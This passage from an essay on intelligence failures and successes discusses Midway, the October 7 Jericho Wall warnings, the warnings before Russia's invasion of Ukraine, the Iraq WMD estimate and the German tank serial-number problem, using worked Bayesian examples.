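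Dahl himself argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that prevention requires precise warning of a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it. Betts partly agrees about September 11. In a review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic (2007) reports that Betts thinks the main failure was collecting too little unambiguous information.

### Midway and the plots that failed

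Dahl tests his explanation on successes as well as failures. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy anticipated a Japanese attack on Midway, an atoll northwest of Hawaii, and sank four carriers. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how codebreakers in Hawaii, who could by then read a small part of the JN-25 traffic, worked out that the target "AF" was Midway. Washington had doubts, so the Americans had Midway send a false, uncoded report that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water. This nearly settled the question, because such a message would have been very unlikely if AF were anywhere else.

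According to Jamie Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl considers the main difference between Pearl Harbor and Midway to be that Admiral Chester Nimitz, the new commander in the Pacific, was receptive to the warning. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) also stresses Nimitz's trust in his analyst. But Nimitz had much better evidence than his predecessor, including a date and a place, and one pair of battles cannot show how much each difference mattered. Receptiveness is also easier to praise in hindsight, since a commander who was as receptive to the bomb-plot message might have been just as receptive to a dozen false leads.

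There are more cases for terrorism. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. The authorities or other outsiders stopped 128 of them, 89 of which were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped stop 11, and chance encounters with police helped stop 8. In one case, a shop employee in New Jersey who was copying a videotape to DVD for customers saw footage of men firing what looked like automatic rifles. He called the police, and the FBI watched the group for 15 months before arresting them for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base.

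Dahl concludes that investigators usually stop plots by obtaining direct information about them, and that brilliant analysis of scattered clues rarely plays a part. This is good evidence of how past plots failed but weaker evidence of what superior inference could achieve, because a much better analyst might have found some of the same plots earlier, or found others that no informant reported. The sample may also overrepresent plots exposed by informants, since plotters who confide in strangers are easier to catch, and some of the plots might never have become attacks. Sculerati adds that police need evidence that will stand up in court, so they tend to set aside the ambiguous information that military commanders are used to acting on.

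Dahl acknowledges that because he studied only unsuccessful plots, he cannot tell whether informants were also close to attacks that succeeded. An informant was close to at least one, the September 11 attacks. In 2000, Mihdhar and another of the hijackers rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant, who did not realize what they were planning.

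## Two attacks whose plans were known in advance

If prevention depends on precise warning, as Dahl argues, the attacker's plan is among the most useful things a spy could steal. Israel obtained Hamas's plan for invading southern Israel more than a year before October 7, 2023, and the invasion still took its army by surprise. American and British intelligence learned of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine months before February 24, 2022. They warned their allies and then the public, but several of the governments they warned did not believe them.

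### "Jericho Wall"

Israeli intelligence found an early outline of the Hamas plan in 2018 and a far more detailed version in May 2022, which it called "Jericho Wall". Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* describes the later version as a document of about 40 pages. The attack would begin with a rocket barrage and drone strikes on the cameras and automated machine guns along the border. Gunmen would then cross by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot to seize towns and a divisional headquarters. Hamas followed the plan closely on October 7 and killed about 1,200 people.

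The document gave no date and did not show whether Hamas had decided to act on it. Officers in the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, wrote in 2022 that it was "not yet possible to determine whether the plan has been fully accepted".

That was a fair reading. Documents and prisoners that Israel has captured since then, during the war, suggest that Hamas took a long time to decide whether to attack. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the operational plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. He lost his post over the disagreement. Hamas also came close to attacking at least twice in the two years before October 7, around the spring holidays. According to Ynetnews' *What we've learned*, it reportedly called off one attack after Herzi Halevi, the Israeli chief of staff, who did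 not know that the plan existed, shared a Passover meal with troops near the border and stayed the night.

A spy who truthfully reported that spring that an attack was days away would have looked wrong a week later. The plan alone gave even less information about timing. An analyst in May 2022 who was certain that Hamas would attack within two years, but had no idea when, would have put the chance of an attack on any particular day at about 1 in 730. That could justify permanently keeping more troops on the border, but the analyst could not have predicted which morning the attack would come.

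### The analyst who recognized the exercise

In July 2023 a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, studied a day-long Hamas exercise and saw that it resembled Jericho Wall. The Jerusalem Post reports that the fighters even used the Quran quotation at the top of the document. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer told her this was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to the newspaper's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.

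She tried again around the end of September, warning in an email that Hamas had practised the plan and that its forces "know how to implement when the order comes" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). The intelligence officer put off the discussion until after Sukkot, a week-long holiday, and Hamas attacked the morning after the holiday ended.

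The analyst and the officer had the same plan and the same report of the exercise, so they disagreed mostly about how to read them. Her reading was better, because most experts had dismissed the plan as beyond Hamas's abilities, and a realistic rehearsal was strong evidence against that view. The rehearsal was much weaker evidence about timing, because an army may rehearse a plan for years before using it. Her email treated the order to attack as still to come.

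It is less clear that her superiors could have known whom to trust. Hanauer and Connell say that many junior analysts and border sentries foresaw a large attack. But Ynetnews reports testimony that only two or three relatively junior people in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out this plan. Nobody has published a record of how often the same people warned of attacks that never happened.

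### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Most senior officers thought Hamas wanted calm and economic growth in Gaza and feared another war, so they treated Jericho Wall as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build one day. In the most extreme scenario prepared by Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border, several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points, whereas thousands crossed on October 7.

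Like the "conception" of 1973, the belief had evidence behind it. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. But an organization saving its strength for a bigger attack would have stayed out too, so Hamas's restraint was only weak evidence for the belief. The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* reports a November 2026 speech in which Halevi said that Hamas had worked hard to encourage the Israeli assessment.

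The belief also led Israel to collect less of the evidence that might have corrected it. Israel moved intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank. Unit 8200 tracked senior Hamas leaders but chose not to track lower-ranking commanders. Roni Numa, the retired general reviewing how the army handled Jericho Wall, has criticized officers who thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him saying that a listener also needs to understand the culture. A transcript can also lose tone and hesitation, which no later analysis can restore.

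In September 2023 the army tried to test its assumptions by setting up "red teams", groups whose job was to challenge the prevailing view. At the end of the month they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation. Being told to disagree evidently did not give the teams a better way to weigh the evidence.

The Mossad apparently did disagree. It concluded that Hamas was not deterred, according to *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, a Hebrew-language investigation by Bergman and Robovitch (2026).

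### The last night

Israeli military investigators believe that Hamas briefed dozens of operatives on the secret date of its attack at first, hundreds by the evening of Friday, October 6, and thousands overnight. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes what the Israelis noticed, including unusual movements in Hamas's rocket forces and the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza.

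Officials found an innocent explanation for each sign. Most of the signs had appeared before without an attack. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had also suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, which could explain why Hamas was taking precautions.

Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted the SIM cards because others had been activated earlier without an attack. JFJFP's *Qatari cash to Hamas key to Oct. 7 attack preparation* reports 38 activated during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in spring 2023. Checking how often a sign appears without an attack is sound practice, but here it did not justify inaction. If such activations occur twice a year in quiet times and also before every attack, and attacks come once in ten years, then one activation in 21 precedes an attack, or about 5 percent. By the earlier threshold rule, an alert is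 then worthwhile if the benefit of a true alarm is more than 20 times the harm of a false one. Waking the soldiers on the border and sending them to their posts would surely have passed that test.

The earlier cases may not have been innocent either. Ramadan in 2023 overlapped with Passover, around the time Hamas seems to have come close to attacking. If the activations that spring were part of the preparations for an attack that Hamas then called off, Shin Bet was taking reassurance from signs of a real plan to attack.

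Most of the people judging these signs did not have the plan in mind. Halevi took part in the night's discussions but learned of Jericho Wall only after the war had begun. Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's Operations Division, had never been briefed on it and heard of the suspicious activity only at 2:30 a.m., as Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports. Shin Bet had received the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had never made it a "reference threat", a scenario to prepare for and collect intelligence against. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the agency's own inquiry called this one of the main reasons for its failure. At 4:30 a.m., about two hours before the attack began, Shin Bet sent a team south to deal with a possible kidnapping.

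Officials also worried that a visible alert would reveal to Hamas how Israel was watching it. They told the border troops nothing. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and Hamas killed 157 of them. The army's investigators later concluded that the military could have improved readiness without exposing its sources, and that one person with all the information would probably have raised an alert.

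### What Israel could have inferred

By August 2023, a better analyst could probably have convinced a receptive army that Hamas was able to carry out the plan. On the night before the attack, the same analyst could have estimated a modest but real chance that it was coming. Predicting the date of October 7 would have required a source close to the Hamas leadership, or surveillance of the mid-level commanders whom Unit 8200 was ignoring.

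Hanauer and Connell go further, and think Israel would probably have prevented or greatly limited the attack if officials had properly analyzed, shared and acted on the intelligence they already had. That is plausible, but it combines three remedies. Emails from Unit 8200 already contained some of the analysis, and a far more brilliant analyst would also have failed if officials had not shared the analysis or acted on it.

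Much of this account comes from agencies investigating themselves. The army and Shin Bet published their main findings in early 2025. According to Lappin, a panel of outside experts reviewed the army's inquiries and concluded in November 2025 that the surprise had not come from a lack of information. Numa's team had two months to report, but in July 2026 he said its work was still unfinished. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026.

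What the political leaders knew is also in dispute. In February 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu published a 55-page account blaming security officials for withholding critical intelligence. Bergman and Robovitch reply that Jericho Wall did reach him.

### What Washington and London knew

The Guardian's *A war foretold*, published in February 2026, reconstructs the warnings before the invasion of Ukraine. It draws on interviews with more than 100 senior intelligence officials and other insiders in many countries, according to Censor.NET's *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*. By October 2021 American agencies had detailed intelligence from inside Russia's political and military leadership. They believed Russia was planning a major attack and that it expected to take Kyiv within about 72 hours. In November President Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to warn Vladimir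 Putin against attacking.

The Americans had a good idea of the plan, but White House officials said in December that they did not think Putin had made a final decision, and they still generally held that view in January. Biden did not announce that he was convinced Putin had decided until February 18, six days before the invasion. American officials had suggested January 20 and February 16 as possible dates, and both passed without an attack.

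NDTV, summarizing the Guardian's account, describes the two governments as certain beforehand. The governments' statements at the time were more cautious. Interviews four years later are weak evidence of how confident they had been, because of hindsight bias.

Russia's military preparations helped to make an invasion look more likely. Anyone could follow Russian troop movements in commercial satellite pictures, but troops at the border were as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. Russia then brought up the support units needed to sustain an offensive, along with medical supplies that included blood. Stored blood spoils within weeks, so an army that is bluffing has less reason to send it. This was still not proof, because a careful bluffer who knew the Americans were watching for blood might have sent some.

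### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted it

French military intelligence saw the same build-up and knew that Russia could invade. It thought that conquering Ukraine would take an enormous toll on Russia, that Putin had better options, and that Russia would at least wait for better weather before attacking. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen, and he was in Kyiv when it began. But in late January he had said publicly that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet decided whether to, which was close to the American position that month.

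Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, also thought that an invasion would be irrational and that the build-up was psychological pressure. He played down the threat partly because talk of war was damaging the economy and he feared that panic would make the country easier to conquer. His public statements are therefore an unreliable guide to how likely he thought an invasion was. Valery Zaluzhny, his military commander, wanted to mobilize faster but met political resistance.

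The Ukrainians expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where they had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, partly because the terrain there looked unsuitable for an offensive. When the invasion came, Russian forces in the north outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

Memories of Iraq made the American warning less persuasive. In 2003 Washington and London had used mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons to justify a war that France and Germany opposed. Suppose two governments both start with a 20 percent estimate of the chance of invasion, and both think Washington would give this warning 90 percent of the time if an invasion were coming. The first thinks there is a 3 percent chance that Washington would give it if no invasion were coming. The second remembers Iraq and puts that chance at 30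 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30 for the first and 3 for the second. If both reason correctly, the first will raise its estimate to 88 percent and the second to 43 percent.

### How far the doubters saw the same evidence

Some intelligence services judged the same question much better than others, but this is not a good test of their reasoning because they probably worked from different material. All of them could see the troops, but probably only the Americans and their closest partners saw most of the secret intelligence about Russian plans in its original form. Biden ordered his officials to share much more than usual with allies, but a recipient who gets a conclusion without its source still has to decide how far to trust the sender. Officials also had reason to be cautious about sharing with Ukraine, because Russian agents had penetrated its security service.

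French intelligence changed its mind on the evening before the invasion, after receiving intelligence from NATO allies. This suggests that it had doubted partly because it lacked evidence, though by then the signs were also stronger for everyone. Secret contacts in Russia could also have misled the doubters. The invasion surprised even some members of the Russian government and armed forces, so a well-placed official who denied that it was coming might have been sincere.

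The French also made an error of reasoning. They were right that an invasion would be extremely damaging to Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected that damage. He seems to have thought that Ukraine would hardly fight, and his subordinates had good reason not to contradict him. To predict someone's decision, an analyst has to know what that person believes, including the false beliefs. Stolen plans gave the Americans evidence of Putin's beliefs, while the French relied more on their own idea of a sensible choice.

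A better analyst in Paris could have avoided this mistake without any new source by asking how the invasion would look to a leader who expected an easy victory. That would have justified taking the American warning more seriously, though not being certain it was right. Better inference might have mattered more in Kyiv. An analyst who saw even a one in four chance of an attack from the north would have had a strong case for moving troops there and mining the roads. Ukraine's leaders would still have had to be willing to accept the economic and political damage.

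### The quick victory that did not come

Most people who foresaw the invasion expected Russia to win quickly. American officials thought Kyiv could easily fall and reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. One American estimate before the war put Russian military deaths at 3,000 to 10,000. By August 2023, American officials put them at about 120,000, though the war had lasted far longer than the earlier estimate assumed.

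This second error may have helped the Americans avoid the first. If an analyst thinks an invasion will succeed, a plan to invade looks sensible and is easier to believe. The French judged the costs more accurately, which made the true plan look implausible to them.

Even a perfect copy of Russia's plan could not have shown how the war would go, because the plan reflected Russian planners' mistaken beliefs about Ukraine. Some of what mattered was secret, such as the poor state of Russian communications and logistics. Even the planners may not have known how bad these were, since subordinates in Moscow had learned to report good news to their superiors. Other questions were still mysteries in Nye's sense, such as whether Zelensky would stay in Kyiv under attack, or how long Ukrainian soldiers would hold out against a much larger force.

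Analysts still had some evidence on these questions. Ukraine had been fighting for eight years and had trained with NATO countries. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later called his doubts about Ukraine's will to fight a bad assessment. The Afghan army had collapsed six months before the invasion, which may have made a second collapse seem more likely. American agencies also appear to have known more about Russia than about Ukraine. A better analyst could have given a long war a substantial probability, but the evidence did not support a confident forecast of Ukrainian success.

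The warnings also affected the war. Because Britain and the United States expected an invasion, they sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles before it began, and these helped to stop the Russian advance. The correct forecast of an attack thus made the predicted quick Russian victory less likely. The expectation of a Ukrainian defeat may have had the opposite effect. Some critics argue that Western governments would have sent more weapons, and sooner, if they had not overrated the Russian army.

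## Iraq's missing weapons and the problem of inferring absence

In 2002, American analysts were confident that Iraq had weapons that did not exist, and this mistake later made allies doubt the warnings about Ukraine. It was an unusual mistake, unlike those before Pearl Harbor and October 7, when analysts failed to foresee a real attack. To get Iraq right, analysts would have had to conclude that a government with a long record of hiding weapons no longer had any.

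### What the estimate concluded

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, American intelligence agencies hurriedly wrote the estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and that it could make biological agents in mobile facilities. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key points and blamed Iraqi concealment. They had high confidence that parts of the programmes were escaping detection.

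Much of their case rested on history. Iraq had used poison gas in its 1980s war with Iran. In November 1990 American analysts had seen no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and concluded that an Iraqi bomb was unlikely before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they thought. Iraqi officials then spent years obstructing UN inspectors and never fully accounted for the weapons they had once declared. The inspectors left in 1998, and a later review for the CIA found that analysts had relied heavily on information from before then.

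Two newer pieces of evidence seemed to confirm the suspicion. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The Energy experts were right, and the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's weapons specialists, who had overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq copied, advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

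President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to explain the errors. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), analysts focused on whether centrifuges could use the tubes and effectively set aside the evidence that rockets were a better match. Some also found it suspicious that Iraq had bought the tubes through intermediaries. But as Jervis notes, UN sanctions also barred Iraq from importing parts for ordinary rockets, so it had the same reason to use intermediaries whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges.

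The other new evidence came from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who supplied almost all the agencies' information about the mobile biological facilities and had made it up. German intelligence controlled access to him, and analysts in Washington read American summaries of German summaries. The only American who met him came away doubtful. Jervis adds that Curveball's story seems to have made the chemical weapons analysts more confident. This was reasonable in principle, because a country building one kind of forbidden weapon is more likely to be building another, but it allowed a single liar to affect several judgments.

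### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which included British and Australian experts and searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, who led the last part of the investigation, describes it in *Finding the Truth*. Before the war, the military and intelligence agencies had listed more than 500 suspect sites. The group visited many of them and found no stockpiles.

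In its 2004 report, which opens with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group found that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned the biological programme by 1996. Investigators did find a small number of old chemical munitions. They also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, though they found no written plan.

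The investigators also had to infer that the weapons were absent. Looters had reached many sites first, prisoners had reasons to lie, and nobody could document the destruction of all the biological agent. Duelfer warned that missing records proved little, because Saddam often did not record his most sensitive decisions. But the investigators' conclusion rests on far better evidence than the prewar estimate, because they could compare hundreds of interviews, including Saddam's, with captured documents and the oil ministry's accounts.

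### Why a disarmed government looked guilty

Duelfer told Congress that Saddam had deliberately left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. His group also found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had any, as RFE/RL reported.

Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, disputes this explanation. He says historians have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general who called it "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from the claim. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". His private remarks are probably better evidence than what he told an interrogator as a prisoner. However, a ruler who avoided written records could have had a strategy that the archives do not show.

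Helfont prefers two other explanations. One, from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, is that the agency that protected Saddam from coups had also hidden weapons for him after the Gulf War. Inspectors later wanted a full account of that deception, and Saddam would have had to open the agency to them to provide it. He had reason to refuse, because American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and Washington had already backed a coup attempt.

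*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers the other explanation, that Iraq had trapped itself. Both further admissions and continued denial made the UN unlikely to lift sanctions. *The Icarus Trap*, in War on the Rocks, explains that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping the documents that could have proved it. When it revealed more of its past programmes in 1995, American officials became more convinced that it was hiding others. A 2006 CIA review, quoted by Time, concluded that Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" steps toward openness had seemed to confirm that it was still concealing evidence.

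These explanations change how much Iraq's obstruction should have counted as evidence of weapons. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds that Iraq has weapons, and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time and a disarmed one only 10 percent. Obstruction then raises the probability of weapons to 90 percent. If fear of a coup would lead a disarmed Iraq to obstruct inspectors 60 percent of the time, obstruction raises the probability only to 60 percent.

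American officials knew about the coup attempt, so a better analyst could have made this adjustment before the war. But it would not have explained why Saddam was behaving in a way that invited an invasion by 2002, which Jervis points out made little sense whether or not he had weapons. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

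### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that if the weapons exist, each inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding them. By Bayes' rule, each inspection that finds nothing then halves the odds. After five independent inspections they are

9 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.28, or a probability of about 22 percent.

If skilled concealment reduces the chance of discovery to 5 percent, the odds after five clean inspections are

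9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7.0, or a probability of about 87 percent.

The table shows how the analyst's belief depends on the assumed chance of discovery.

| Chance that one inspection finds existing weapons | Belief after 5 clean inspections | Belief after 20 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | less than 0.001% |
| 20% | 75% | 9% |
| 5% | 87% | 76% |
| 1% | 90% | 88% |

An analyst who starts out 90 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and who assumes each inspection has a 5 percent chance of finding them if they exist, needs 43 clean inspections before that probability falls below 50 percent. Real inspections are also rarely independent. If they all follow the same mistaken list of sites, twenty inspections provide little more evidence than one.

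States do sometimes hide weapons programmes successfully. For years Western governments did not know that the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty. But Jervis argues that analysts treated Iraqi concealment as a fact, when it was a hypothesis that needed its own evidence.

An analyst can instead leave open how good the concealment is. Suppose that, if Iraq has weapons, the chance that each inspection finds them is equally likely to be 50 percent or 5 percent. After five clean inspections, the probability that Iraq has weapons falls from 90 to 78 percent, while the probability that any existing weapons are well hidden rises from 50 to 96 percent. A CIA memo that Jervis quotes contains only the second inference, that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that Iraq's biological weapons facilities were "well hidden".

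An inspection that finds nothing should never make weapons seem more likely, as long as inspections are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when there are. Even if an inspection has only a 5 percent chance of finding weapons that exist, the first one to find nothing should lower the estimated probability of weapons from 90 to 89.5 percent. Spy hunters have made similar mistakes by treating a suspect's apparent innocence as a sign of skill.

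### How much better the estimate could have been

The WMD Commission faulted analysts for turning a suspicion that Iraq had weapons into a presumption, and then demanding proof that Iraq was disarmed. It did not fault the suspicion itself. When Iraq said that its aluminum tubes were for rockets, for example, CIA analysts called this a probable cover story. The commission thought the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth.

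Jervis agrees that the agencies were far too certain and considered no real alternative. But he argues that the best reading of the evidence in 2002 was still that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. He notes that all the other intelligence services apparently believed the programmes existed, including those of countries that opposed the war, and that no outside observer proposed anything close to the truth.

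Parts of the truth would also have sounded absurd. Iraqi scientists, for instance, could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his reaction. Dujmovic reports that Betts similarly thinks analysts can be wrong for the right reasons.

The commission also conceded that doubts would have remained even if the United States had recruited one of the few confidants who knew Saddam's decisions. Its disagreement with Jervis is therefore mostly about how much the estimate would have changed with better work, which varies by weapon. Jervis thinks that without Curveball, and with a different CIA analyst assessing the tubes, the biological and nuclear judgments would have been much less alarming.

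The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth on nuclear weapons. It thought Saddam still wanted them but judged that the evidence did not show a comprehensive effort to get them. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that it was seeking uranium from Africa. The agencies later withdrew the reporting on uranium from Niger because it was based on forged documents.

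Jervis's argument is stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003. By March, UN inspectors had returned, found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site, and seen Iraqis using the aluminium tubes in rockets. An analyst who began 75 percent confident that Iraq had weapons, and who gave each inspection a 20 percent chance of finding them if they existed, would have been about 50 percent confident after five inspections found nothing.

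The agencies did not reconsider. Britain's official inquiry, the Butler Review, called the lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd", although it also found that the inspectors had time to follow up only half of the British leads. Duelfer later called Iraq's decision to readmit the inspectors a key indicator that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004), but at the time the agencies thought the decision partly showed Saddam's confidence that he could hide weapons.

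### Whether political pressure mattered more

Many critics think the analysts' reasoning mattered less than the Bush administration's determination to go to war. Parry (2006), in *Why U.S. Intelligence Failed, Redux*, cites criticism of the administration by Paul Pillar, who had been the CIA's senior analyst for the Middle East. He also cites a British record of a July 2002 meeting at which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described his talks in Washington and said that the intelligence and facts were being "fixed around the policy".

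The public version of the estimate, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), states as fact that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, whereas the classified version began the same claim with "We judge that". The Carnegie Endowment (2004) called the differences between the two versions striking and accused the intelligence agencies of misrepresenting their own findings. According to the National Security Archive, a draft of the public paper existed long before the agencies compiled the classified estimate.

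The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the prewar assessments, and analysts told it that they had not changed their judgments to please anyone. This too is an inference from absence, and it is strong only if analysts who had bent to pressure would have noticed and admitted it. When a Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who led a CIA review, that his committee could not find any such people, Kerr replied that they might be "wiser than to come talk to you". Time's *No Holds Barred* reported that the commission also did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence in public.

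Jervis makes a better case against the pressure theory by comparing situations where the pressure differed. Foreign services reached much the same conclusion without that pressure. American analysts also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al Qaeda, and many of their beliefs about his weapons dated from the Clinton years. Jervis thinks the remark by the head of MI6 referred only to the supposed al Qaeda links, although the sentence before the remark mentions weapons as well as terrorism.

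He does accept that the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty and discouraged second thoughts. He suspects this atmosphere mattered most in the last months, when the agencies failed to reconsider. When one official questioned using Curveball's claims in Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the UN, his boss replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

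### Listing the traces in advance

Jervis recommends asking beforehand what Iraq would have to do if it had a weapons programme, and what analysts should expect to see. The agencies calculated that Iraq would need about 25,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for roughly two bombs a year. An effort of that size would require many parts besides tubes. Analysts saw Iraq trying to buy magnets and machine tools, but these also had ordinary uses, and Jervis notes the lack of evidence that it was seeking other centrifuge components. Similarly, mobile biological laboratories should have had safety measures, but nobody observed them.

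Suppose analysts list four traces of a nuclear programme. They expect to see each one 60 percent of the time if the programme is real and 20 percent of the time if it is not, and they treat the four as independent. Seeing a trace then triples the odds that the programme is real, and failing to see it halves them. If analysts start out 90 percent confident and no trace appears, their confidence should fall to 36 percent. If only one appears, it should fall to about 77 percent. An analyst who counted that one trace but ignored the three missing ones would instead become 96 percent confident.

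Listing the expected traces early prevents analysts from explaining away each one that turns out to be missing. They also have to collect reports of finding nothing. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons, and a well-placed source who had seen no sign of them was unlikely to prompt a report. British intelligence was more careful during the Second World War. After early reports of a new German weapon, it worded its further inquiries so that they did not reveal what it expected to hear.

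If Iraq was still deceiving inspectors on a large scale, someone should occasionally have caught it doing so. Jervis notes that analysts had no series of recently exposed deceptions to support their belief that Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes.

This method would have worked better for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could have restarted a basic biological programme within a few weeks or months, using civilian equipment and scientists it already had. One Iraqi official had kept some of the old programme's starter cultures for growing biological agents, and nobody outside Iraq found them until after the invasion.

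## Archival tests of estimates of capabilities and intentions

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the Allies could check their wartime estimates against the production statistics of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. By far the most accurate estimates came from the serial numbers that German factories put on their equipment to trace faults and manage spare parts.

### Counting German tanks

Suppose an enemy numbers its tanks from 1 to N, and an army captures k of them at random. If m is the highest serial number among them, the best estimate of the total, as Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, show, is

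N ≈ m + m/k − 1

Five tanks with a highest serial of 60 therefore imply 60 + 12 − 1 = 71 tanks. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) explains the formula in terms of gaps. The 55 missing numbers below 60 form five gaps with an average length of 11, so the estimator adds one more average gap above the highest serial. The estimator is right on average. If there are 71 tanks, for example, the highest of five random serials averages exactly 60.

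A single sample can still mislead. If there were 107 tanks, five random captures would all have serial numbers of 60 or less about 5 percent of the time. But the range narrows quickly with more captures. With 20 captured tanks and a highest serial number of 60, the estimate is 62, and even if there were only 68 tanks, all 20 serial numbers would be 60 or less only about 5 percent of the time.

The wartime problem was messier because some serial numbers were never used. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how American analysts in London worked on it from 1943. German authorities gave manufacturers serials in blocks of 100, and manufacturers often left the end of a block unused when the design changed. For one type of tank, 37 percent of the serials the analysts had fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18 percent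 in the last. They used this pattern to estimate how many numbers were unused.

For June 1940, serial numbers implied German production of 169 tanks a month. Conventional intelligence had put it at 1,000, and German records showed 122. The serial number estimate was 244 for June 1941, when actual production was 271, and 327 for August 1942, when it was 342. Conventional analysts had relied on prewar data and on reports from spies and prisoners. Those reports were so contradictory that they could support almost any number, so the analysts fell back on what seemed reasonable, which after Germany's early victories was a very high figure.

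The comparison slightly overstates the statisticians' advantage, because the conventional figures date from August 1942 and many of the serials came from documents captured in North Africa. Tires provide a clearer test of reasoning. British experts already had markings from about 2,000 German tires, but used them mainly to identify the makers. The Americans used these and later samples to estimate that Germany produced 175,500 tires a month in early 1943. German production averaged 186,100 a month that year, while other methods had given estimates of 900,000 to 1.2 million.

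The analysts could sometimes estimate production from very little evidence. Before the Normandy landings they had only two Panther tanks to examine. They used the mold numbers on the rubber wheels to estimate how many molds the factories had, and from that how many tanks the factories could supply with wheels. Their estimate for February 1944 was 270 Panthers, and the true figure was 276. The close match was partly luck, because they had to guess how many wheels went to repairs.

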